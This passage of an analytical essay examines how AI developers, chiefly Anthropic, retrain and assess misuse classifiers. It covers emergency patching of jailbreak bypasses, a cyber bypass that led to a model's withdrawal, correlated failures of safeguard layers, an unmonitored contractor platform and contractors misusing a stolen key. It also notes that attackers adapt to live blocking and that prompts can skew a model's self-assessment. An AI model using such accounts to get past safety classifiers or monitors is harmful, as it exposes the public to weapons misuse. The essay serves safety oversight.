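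The patch has the lowest exposure in both columns because it only adds blocks to the existing classifier. But the table leaves out the harmless requests that the patch would also block. Compared with a full review alone, the patch cuts exposure to a public bypass by nearly 12 days, which would justify a good deal of inconvenience. It cuts exposure to a private bypass by just over a day, which may not justify two weeks of false alarms for biology students who use the service.

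When a bypass is public or in use, it is better to deploy an emergency patch first and do the full review afterward, provided the patch is narrow enough to spare most legitimate users. The patch should also have an expiry date, so that the developer can't put off the review indefinitely. If nobody can write a narrow patch, the developer can restrict or withdraw the model, which ends the exposure but means that users lose some or all access during the delay.

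Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a similar rule for the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The company would begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming the bypass's severity. By the arithmetic above, a developer should act much earlier, as soon as a dangerous bypass is public.

### Approving future changes in advance

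Medical regulators have had to decide how to treat software that changes after approval. A company that sells AI for reading scans may want to retrain it on images from new hospitals, but submitting a new application for every update would be slow. In 2022, the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the company doesn't need a new application.

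The FDA's final guidance from December 2024 divides a plan for updating AI software into three parts. The company first describes the specific changes it expects to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the system, and test and release each change, including the results a change must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If an update fails the agreed tests, the company may not release it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

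Much of this would work for misuse classifiers. A plan could let a developer retrain on new attacks under the same written rules, as long as the new version still blocked every earlier family of attacks at a stated rate and kept false positives below a limit in each subject. Rewriting the rules, as Anthropic did for biology in August, would fall outside the plan and need a full review. Because the developer would have chosen the tests in advance, it would be harder to drop one in the rush to fix a circulating bypass.

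The FDA's approach to evidence applies less well here, because medical devices rarely face an adversary. A representative sample of past scans is reasonable evidence about next year's, since tumours don't change their appearance when the software improves. Because attackers do adapt, a plan for a misuse classifier would have to require testers to try new attacks on each new version, and the plan's approval should lapse when attack techniques improve substantially. The developer would also have to keep some of the tests secret, or attackers could concentrate on whatever the tests left out.

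Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

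A misuse classifier can develop a feedback loop if its developer trains the next version on conversations that the current one flagged, without checking them carefully. If the current version wrongly flags questions about vaccines, the next one learns to treat such questions as dangerous and flags more of them. Attacks that the current version misses never enter the training data. A developer can break the loop by having people label a random sample of unflagged conversations as well, though serious attacks are so rare that the sample would mostly correct false positives.

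Article 15 doesn't specify how much poisoning a system must withstand or which tests an update must pass. A general chatbot's misuse classifier also isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 43 contains a counterpart to the FDA's plans. When a high-risk system keeps learning, changes that the provider specified at its first assessment don't trigger another assessment.

A developer could sensibly combine the two regimes, using the FDA's procedure to decide which updates need review and Article 15's list of threats to decide what the review should test. The developer would still lack the outside body that both regimes rely on for at least some systems. The FDA approves the plan before a company can use it, but no agency routinely approves updates to misuse classifiers. In June 2026 the US government briefly played a similar role.

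### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, after its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had bypassed the model's cyber safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

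The two sides agree that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities after the bypass and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. They disagree about how dangerous that was.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business, 2026) reported that it opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the export control order was based on the government's own risk evaluation, not a phone call from Amazon (S&P Global, 2026). Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed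 the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and the results minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration the company had reviewed involved a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. In later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic also disputed the account of its conduct. A source close to the company said officials had given it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat, and that it had never refused to fix anything.

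Anthropic's argument depends partly on its classifiers' safety margin, the probably harmless requests that they also block. It had made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A bypass that works only on requests within the margin gets past the classifiers but unlocks little that is dangerous. Anthropic placed Amazon's bypass in this category.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to read Amazon's findings, largely agreed. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work and that no developer could remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi denied that there had been a real bypass but still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down. His position is consistent, because a developer can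 have good reason to pause a model while investigating a report that later turns out to be minor.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about what the bypass could have produced on harder targets, where Mythos 5 outperforms other models. A direct test would apply the bypass to tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic would be right about the bypass's severity if it failed on those tasks; otherwise the government would be. Neither side's public account includes results from such a test.

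### What the repair proved

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. A US official told Axios that Anthropic had wanted to show the problem was already resolved (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged the changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

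Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The company said the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already found the first version too restrictive.

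The table compares the public accounts of the repair with the steps of change control.

| Step | What Anthropic or officials reported | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the candidate | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Whether it tested the exact version that Anthropic released |
| Rerun old attacks | A block rate above 99% for the reported technique | Results for altered versions and other known attacks |
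| Test harmless use | More false positives in coding and debugging | How many more, and for which kinds of work |
| Test fresh attacks | Government testing, and a public programme for reporting bypasses after the relaunch | Hours spent, bypasses found, and whether a dedicated bounty came before release |
| Release in stages | Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own services, with other companies' clouds to follow | Whether the new classifier first ran on a small share of traffic |
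| Keep a fallback | Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 | What Anthropic would do if the new classifier failed |
| Record approval | Agency heads approved the changes | Which test results they saw |

The figure of over 99% shows that Anthropic fixed the reported vulnerability, which is the easiest thing for a retrained classifier to do. Peng and colleagues found that a retrained classifier does less well against altered versions of an attack. Attackers who read about the repair would presumably try alterations first, so a block rate for altered versions would be a much better guide to how long the repair might last.

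According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Because that description also covers the version the government had forced offline, it can't show what the repair improved.

Lifting the controls is also limited evidence about the classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the risks the two models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments. Officials may have relied partly on those promises, which would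 have been reasonable but wouldn't show that the new classifier was robust.

Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks during the repair, so Anthropic had time for a full review without the risk that someone would use the bypass. But its customers, including people who defend software against attacks, had no access either, so the company was still under pressure to finish quickly.

What the block rate means also depends on the unresolved dispute over severity. Blocking the technique more than 99% of the time keeps a dangerous ability from attackers if the government was right. But if Moussouris was right, many of the blocked requests are ordinary repair work, and that rate partly measures how often the classifier now blocks defenders.

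## Counting only the layers that fail independently

If a retrained classifier goes live with a gap that its tests missed, only the developer's other safeguards can stop an attacker who finds it. In engineering, defence in depth means having several safeguards, so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm. Anthropic describes its classifiers as part of a set of safeguards that includes access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which reviews conversations after the user already has the answers.

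Suppose a classifier and a second safeguard each miss 5% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, only 0.25%, or one request in 400, gets past both. Independence here means that the second safeguard does as well on the requests the classifier missed as on all the others, because it doesn't fail for the same reason. Most real layers are only partly independent, so multiplying their miss rates overstates the protection they provide.

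Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a style of request that neither has learned to recognise. Reliability engineers handle this with the beta-factor model, in which *p* is each layer's miss rate and *β* is the share of its failures that have the common cause:

*joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

With *p* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.2, the first term is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so 1% of harmful requests get past both layers for the shared reason. Each layer misses another 4% for reasons of its own. Those failures are independent, so they coincide on 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16%, of requests. The total is 1.16%, more than four times the rate from simple multiplication.

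The table shows how quickly shared failures eliminate the benefit of extra layers when each layer misses 5% and all have the same weakness.

| Share of failures with a common cause (*β*) | Two layers both miss | Three layers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 0.2 | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 0.5 | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

When *β* is 0.2, a third layer with the same weakness barely helps, because it can't lower the 1% that the shared cause lets through. A third layer independent of the other two would cut the joint failure rate from 1.16% to about 0.06%.

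In the two-layer example, the second layer catches 95% of all harmful requests but only about 77% of those that the first layer missed. An assessor should ask for the lower figure. A developer can estimate it by running the second layer on every bypass that has beaten the classifier, though there may be few of them. If the second layer caught 15 of 20, its true catch rate on such bypasses could be from about 51% to 91%.

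The formula also underestimates the risk, because it averages over requests while attackers look for the ones that work. An attacker who finds the shared weakness can get past both layers every time, even if it affects only 1% of the requests in the developer's tests.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and taking the majority answer. The method depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification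 and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers ran every version on the same million random test cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed.

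Some pairs did far worse than that average suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests and one Irvine program failed on 936. If those failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same test, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 of the tests the Virginia program failed. It would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program, even though it was right 99.9% of the time.

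About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program. These came from shared misunderstandings. For example, four programmers made the same wrong assumption about how to compare angles. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The same could happen with AI safeguards, because each time a developer fixes the bypasses that its testers find, the remaining ones are more likely to be requests that any language model would struggle to judge.

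The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment so strongly that the researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But they drew the fairly modest conclusion that separate versions might still be worth having, as long as nobody calculated the benefit by assuming independence. They also pointed out that hardware designers look for shared failures and change the design to remove them.

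Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish whether the layers of a very reliable system fail independently. Suppose two layers each miss one attack in 10,000. If they were independent, both would miss the same attack one time in 100 million, and by the rule of three a developer would need about 300 million tests without a joint miss to confirm that rate. The developer therefore has to argue for independence from how it built the layers.

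*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have revived interest in writing many versions of a program because they make each version easy to produce. Versions written by a single model would probably share more mistakes than versions written by 27 people. The same concern applies to a group of classifiers that vote. Training them on separate data limits what one poisoner can do, but if they all start from the same language model, they may share its weaknesses.

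### What each layer shares with the classifier

The table lists the layers a developer might count alongside a misuse classifier. It is based on Anthropic's safeguards because Anthropic has published the most about its own. Some entries are inferences from how each layer works.

| Layer | Training data | Model | Infrastructure | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Partly shared | Same family of models | Same service | Teams that work closely together |
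| Later review of conversations | Similar rules and labels | Often the same model | Same logs and settings | Same safeguards team |
| Identity checks and vetted access | None | None | The settings that grant exemptions | Partly shared |
| Account bans | None of their own | Whichever model raised the flag | Same logs and accounts | Same reviewers |
| Threat intelligence | Findings feed into later safeguards | Little | Little | Mostly separate, including outside firms |
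| Protection of model weights | None | None | Some internal systems | Mostly separate |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Perhaps the same lists of dangerous organisms | None | None | None |

Refusal training is the layer most closely tied to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its classifiers are prompted or fine-tuned Claude models. Harmful outputs that staff find can also feed into the main model's training, and the safeguards team works closely with the people who fine-tune it. This cooperation probably improves both layers, but it also means that a mistaken idea of what is dangerous could affect both.

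An assessor can also count refusal training twice by accident. When Sharma and colleagues measured how many attacks got past their classifiers, the model behind the classifiers could still refuse, so the 4.4% success rate already includes the effect of refusal training. Multiplying that rate by 86%, the success rate of attacks on the model alone, would count the same refusals again.

Identity checks have little in common with a classifier, since an oddly worded prompt won't fool a person reviewing a company's application. But at Anthropic, a customer who passes vetting may then use the model without the classifier. In February 2026, Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions. It also offered its models without classifiers on classified networks to US government users with security clearances, with no fixed limit on the number of users. A few hundred other users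 had exemptions.

Vetting replaces the classifier for all of these users, so an attacker who obtained an exempt account would have to beat only one of the two layers. The layers' miss rates shouldn't be multiplied here, because no exempt request faces both. Anthropic has tried to limit this risk. Since November 2025 it has granted exemptions to the individuals who need them instead of to whole large organisations, and it pays outside firms to look for access keys stolen from exempt customers.

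Account bans can be only as independent as whatever triggers them. If staff ban only the people the classifier flags, they will never notice someone who has found a way past it. A ban that follows a tip or a police inquiry is much more valuable as a second layer, though a banned user may still be able to open another account.

Threat intelligence fails more independently of the classifier, because a classifier's mistake doesn't hide a post on a criminal forum. But it can find only what people share, sell or otherwise reveal, so it would miss a careful attacker working alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some biological misuse. Only one involved Fable or Mythos-class models, a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. The company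 does catch real misuse, but we can't tell from these cases how much it misses.

Protecting the model's weights doesn't stop someone from getting a harmful answer through the ordinary service, so it doesn't lower the joint miss rate for that kind of misuse. Anthropic also doesn't claim to protect the weights from theft by sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

Controls outside AI are the most independent. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and check the requested sequences for dangerous ones. This screening happens later, when an attacker who has advice tries to get materials, and it involves none of the developer's models, systems or staff. The developer's safeguards and the screening could still miss the same organism if both relied on the same list of dangerous ones, much as the 27 students worked from one specification.

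An AI developer can't promise that other companies will screen well, so it should disclose when a commitment relies on their screening. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) asks governments to invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out, which suggests the company thinks existing controls need strengthening.

### How independent is a model's judgement of its own conversation?

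In May 2025, Anthropic planned to find bypasses in use through offline monitoring, which reviews conversations later. It expected this to be more accurate than the live classifiers because it had more time and compute. By February 2026, the company had "de-emphasized this measure" because it found the results were not "actionable enough to prioritize". Yet in June it began using self-assessment, in which Claude judges the safety of a conversation just after responding.

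Several changes probably explain the reversal. Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic to its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, so reviewers have more to look back on. Self-assessment also adds less than 2% to compute, because Claude has just processed the conversation and needs to write only about ten more tokens. By comparison, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026) that having a separate model reread each conversation can take up nearly a quarter of a system's compute.

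The results are also easier to act on. Each night the system groups flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. Suppose a harmless user has 20 conversations in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, and staff review only accounts with at least three flags (the 20 and the three are invented). If false flags occur independently, staff would review about one such user in 1,000. They would review a virologist whose daily work resembles misuse much more often.

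In tests on Fable 5, Zhang and colleagues found that self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful and 94% of those it ranked as high priority, with 1% false positives. Most of the conversations in the test may have been easy for any classifier to recognise, so it would be wrong to treat the other 22% as a miss rate and multiply it by the live classifier's to estimate how often both fail. The useful figure would be the share of conversations missed by the live classifier that self-assessment flags.

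That share is probably lower, because Anthropic trained self-assessment on examples written by a stronger Claude model, Claude Mythos Preview. If that model's examples were wrong about some kind of request, self-assessment could learn the same mistake, and comparing it with another Claude-based classifier might not reveal the mistake.

O'Shei (2026) objects more directly in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. A prompt that persuades Claude to give a harmful answer is still in Claude's context when it judges that answer, so the prompt may distort the judgement too. O'Shei calls this a circular dependency. A small separate classifier may understand less, but it is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model. O'Shei expects businesses to keep fixed external controls alongside self-assessment.

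One of Anthropic's tests gives some support to this worry. When the researchers used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to Ifeng. That means it stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, far less than the 78% might suggest. This is partly because attackers can see when a live system blocks them and keep adjusting until they get through, while they get no such feedback when the self-assessment runs offline.

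Secrecy therefore gives self-assessment a kind of independence that doesn't come from its model or training data. An attacker can practise against the live classifier until something works, but can't tell whether the same prompt also fooled the later review. This advantage would shrink if Anthropic banned people quickly enough for them to work out which conversations had led to the ban.

Self-assessment also performed well on kinds of harm that the researchers had deliberately left out of its training data, including cyberattacks and fraud. Since June, it has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. In one case, a customer had made more than 100,000 requests involving child abuse. Self-assessment and the other safeguards don't fail on all the same conversations, so *β* is below 1. But none of these examples involved biological weapons, where requests often look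 like legitimate research and the safeguards may miss the same conversations more often.

Long projects give the later review more chances to catch an attacker. If an attacker needed ten conversations, and each had an independent 22% chance of escaping notice, the chance of all ten escaping would be less than one in a million. But if conversations escape because of the way the attacker writes, all ten might well escape together, and the chance would be closer to 22%. Anthropic could narrow this range by running self-assessment on complete attacks saved from its bug bounty.

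Zhang and colleagues add that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. This use makes the layers more alike, because a classifier retrained on conversations that self-assessment flagged will learn nothing from those that self-assessment missed. To keep the layers more independent, the developer could withhold some sources of new attacks from one of them.

Coverage matters too, because a review can only catch misuse in the conversations it covers. Anthropic has agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that in November 2026 the company began a public beta of a tool that looks for misuse spread across many of these customers' requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. An assessor would want to know whether a customer could switch the tool off.

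### The eleven-month gap

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several safeguards at once. Anthropic had one on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Its biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when the company first released a model with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

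According to The Next Web, the cause was a single setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging, so the unblocked exchanges never reached any review system. If the classifier had only failed to block, there would have been records for someone to notice. Anthropic later had to go back to the raw transcripts to find the affected exchanges.

Staff may well have believed coverage was complete. A recruiting post from this period, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, described classifiers and probes that "run over every Opus conversation", although this may have referred only to customers' conversations.

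Vetting should have been the remaining layer, but outside vendors did it. Anthropic now says many of them couldn't have screened out even the poorly resourced attackers in its threat model for known weapons. It acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people typed during the affected period for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the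 gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

This is reasonably good evidence that nobody openly used the platforms to plan an attack, but weaker evidence that nobody did so covertly. An attacker hired as a red-teamer would have had a good excuse for asking dangerous questions, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. They found nothing clearly concerning in those 30, but that result is consistent with problems in up to about a tenth of the rest, or roughly 35 transcripts. Reading all 378 would have been a small job compared with checking 133 million exchanges.

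The short conversations are only partly reassuring, since Anthropic's threat model describes an attacker who asks one question at a time over weeks or months. Grouping the transcripts by contractor would test for that pattern better than judging each one separately. A Claude model chose what people read in the review, so the review could also have missed a request that Claude models generally fail to recognise as dangerous.

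Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report while the gap was still open, and later admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August it revised its February rating of known chemical and biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" and noted that neither of the two ratings that worsened went above "low". Anthropic assigned the new rating itself, and METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered a different part of the document.

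The revision seems right even if nobody misused the platforms, because the February rating was based on a list of safeguards, and several of them were not working for 133 million exchanges. Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This likelihood may matter more than the gap, because it lowers confidence in every unchecked service.

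Another incident on the same platforms supports the same conclusion. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they used Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers that block misuse. So the access controls and the classifier were both missing for the same people at the same time. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes.

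### Finding shared faults before attackers do

Shared settings can undo the benefit of a second layer even when its model and training data are completely different from the first layer's. Suppose a classifier and a logging system are each switched off by mistake 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, both are off at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If one setting controls both, that rises to more than three and a half days a year.

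A developer can look for settings that layers share by asking, for each pair of layers, which single mistake would disable both. It can then test the answer by turning off the classifier for a test account, sending harmful requests, and seeing whether any other safeguard raises an alarm. On the contractors' platforms before April 2026, such a test would probably have raised no alarm.

An even simpler check is to compare how many exchanges each service handles with how many the classifier judged. The first count should come from a separate system, such as the one that tracks computing costs, so that no safety setting can affect both numbers. Within the first few months, this comparison would have shown millions of exchanges on the contractors' platforms and no classifier decisions. It is valuable as an independent check in large part because it requires no understanding of biology, bypasses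 or language models.

Anthropic has started to address similar mistakes elsewhere. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of the company's most capable AI agents. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

An assessor should count as one layer all those that a single fault could disable. On the contractors' platforms, one setting turned off the classifier, the later review and any bans based on either, so these count as one layer. That left the model's refusal training, which stops few determined attackers, and the vendors' vetting, which Anthropic now considers too weak to have stopped the people it was worried about.

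## Having outsiders check the safeguard

When Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report, its biological classifiers had been missing from the contractors' platforms for nine months. Readers of the report could not have discovered this, because the evidence was in Anthropic's own systems. A third-party audit, in which people the developer does not control examine a safeguard and its evidence, might have found the gap, but only if the auditors had checked which services the classifiers covered. Attacking the public service or checking the report's reasoning would not have revealed it.

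Outsiders can check a safeguard in four ways, and they learn something different from each.

| Outside check | What it can establish about a retrained classifier | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the deployed system | That a particular version has a weakness | That this version has no other weaknesses, or that the next one will be as good |
| Reviewing the developer's written argument | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence presented | Whether that evidence is true and complete |
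| Auditing records and processes | Whether the developer followed its own rules for each update | Whether those rules are strict enough to stop attackers |
| Inspection under law | Whether the developer met its legal duties, using evidence it would rather not share | Anything that the inspectors' own tests and document reviews would miss |

### What government testers found

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, attacked the company's classifiers. They tested several versions on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release.

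The testers had much more access than an ordinary attacker. Anthropic gave them prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the model with every level of protection, from none to full, so they could develop an attack against the unguarded model and then adapt it to each added layer. They also had the system's design, a list of its known weaknesses and the specific requests it was supposed to block. They could see the classifiers' scores, whereas an ordinary user learns only whether a request got through.

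The testers found several universal bypasses, as well as weaknesses in early versions that let some attacks escape detection. Anthropic patched some of these individually. It decided that one universal bypass revealed a whole class of weakness, and restructured its safeguards to address that class. It didn't describe the new design, but the exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues published four months later is a plausible candidate. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak bypass into an effective universal one.

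This is good evidence that skilled outsiders find problems that a developer's own staff miss, and that their findings can lead to more than a patch. It is much less useful for estimating how often an attacker would succeed. Anthropic wrote the account and gave no figures for hours spent, success rates or repair times. The testers' access also made bypasses much easier to find, so one that took them a day might take an amateur months. For the same reason, it would be much more reassuring if testers with this much access found nothing than if bug bounty participants found nothing.

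Anthropic's redesign also made the earlier test results largely obsolete. Outsiders can keep up with a changing classifier only if they test it repeatedly. Anthropic continued to give both bodies its latest systems and was in daily contact with them during critical phases.

In 2026, the UK institute also got past the safeguards of both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours. Because one institute attacked both systems, these results are easier to compare than those of two companies' bug bounties. They suggest that a skilled team could get past either company's safeguards in less than a day.

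In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi concluded from the August document that the institute was much better at finding new bypasses than Anthropic's other sources. In October, Anthropic announced that its internal testers had matched all its bounty participants combined. Those participants were probably weaker than the institute, so matching the institute would be a harder goal.

All of this testing is voluntary, so a developer that disliked the results could stop cooperating. It might then have to explain why to its customers and the government.

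### A worked example of reviewing an argument

In spring 2026, METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which covered the risk that AI could automate research and development. The review shows how much an outsider can learn from a developer's written argument, but given the section's topic, it isn't evidence about whether the classifiers work.

Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of even the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff because the model had become too capable for most of the company's tests.

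METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with the survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who saw no chance, so the results couldn't support a claim that the risk was very low.

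Five survey participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also pointed out that people may give more reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

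The reasoning also had a gap, because ruling out full automation didn't rule out the risk. If an AI system ran every experiment while humans chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, but it could still progress dangerously fast.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but judged that the report did not adequately support it. METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. An outside reviewer can therefore endorse a developer's conclusion while rejecting its argument. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have left out METR's criticism of the report, which was the more useful finding.

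A reviewer could examine the case for a classifier in the same way. Anthropic's estimate that effective public bypasses would be available on at most one day in 5 to 10 depends on repair times, which it didn't publish. The reviewer should first ask for those times, then for evidence that Anthropic's searchers would have noticed a public bypass. METR's other reason for agreeing would be much weaker for biological weapons. People would probably notice if a widely used model had automated a field of research, but biological attacks are so rare that months without a reported one are weak evidence of safety.

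### What changed after the review

METR wrote two versions of its review. The first covers the report as it stood in April. The second leaves out two objections, including the one about the miscounted answer, because METR expected Anthropic to fix those problems. Both versions include the main objections to the survey.

The review took 52 days from its official start to the delivery of both versions. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. A developer that updated its classifier weekly would have released seven updates in those 52 days.

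In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access" to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools.

This access helped METR reach a less reassuring conclusion about the next report. On November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, as Zinner reported, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic may have reached that view independently, but the timing suggests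 that METR was asking the right question.

### Has anyone reviewed the biological-weapons section?

METR didn't check the safeguard. Its review of the February report did not cover the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, fields in which METR says it lacks expertise. Its published reviews of the August report cover misaligned AI systems and automated research.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examined biological and chemical risk, but only for one model, Mythos 5.1, and only from public evidence. It agreed with Anthropic that the model probably couldn't replace the rare experts needed to create a new kind of weapon. But it called it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had not asked any third party to check this before release, although it had done so for other risks. Anthropic's conclusion may have depended on the judgement of fewer than ten experts, only three of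 whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

That question is about what the model can do. Anthropic already accepts that Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people make known weapons, so for those weapons the important question is whether the safeguards work, which MCNAIR's review doesn't assess.

If outsiders have reviewed the weapons section, the reviewer was most likely SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. MCNAIR cites a SecureBio report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a model for how assessors can work with non-public data, and Anthropic named SecureBio as one of its evaluators in October. Given SecureBio's specialty, its report presumably covered biological weapons, but MCNAIR doesn't say whether SecureBio examined the classifiers, their repair times or the process for retraining them. Anyone relying on Anthropic's commitment should ask whether it did, because experts could easily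 review the model's biological knowledge without examining the classifier.

### What an auditor of a retrained classifier needs

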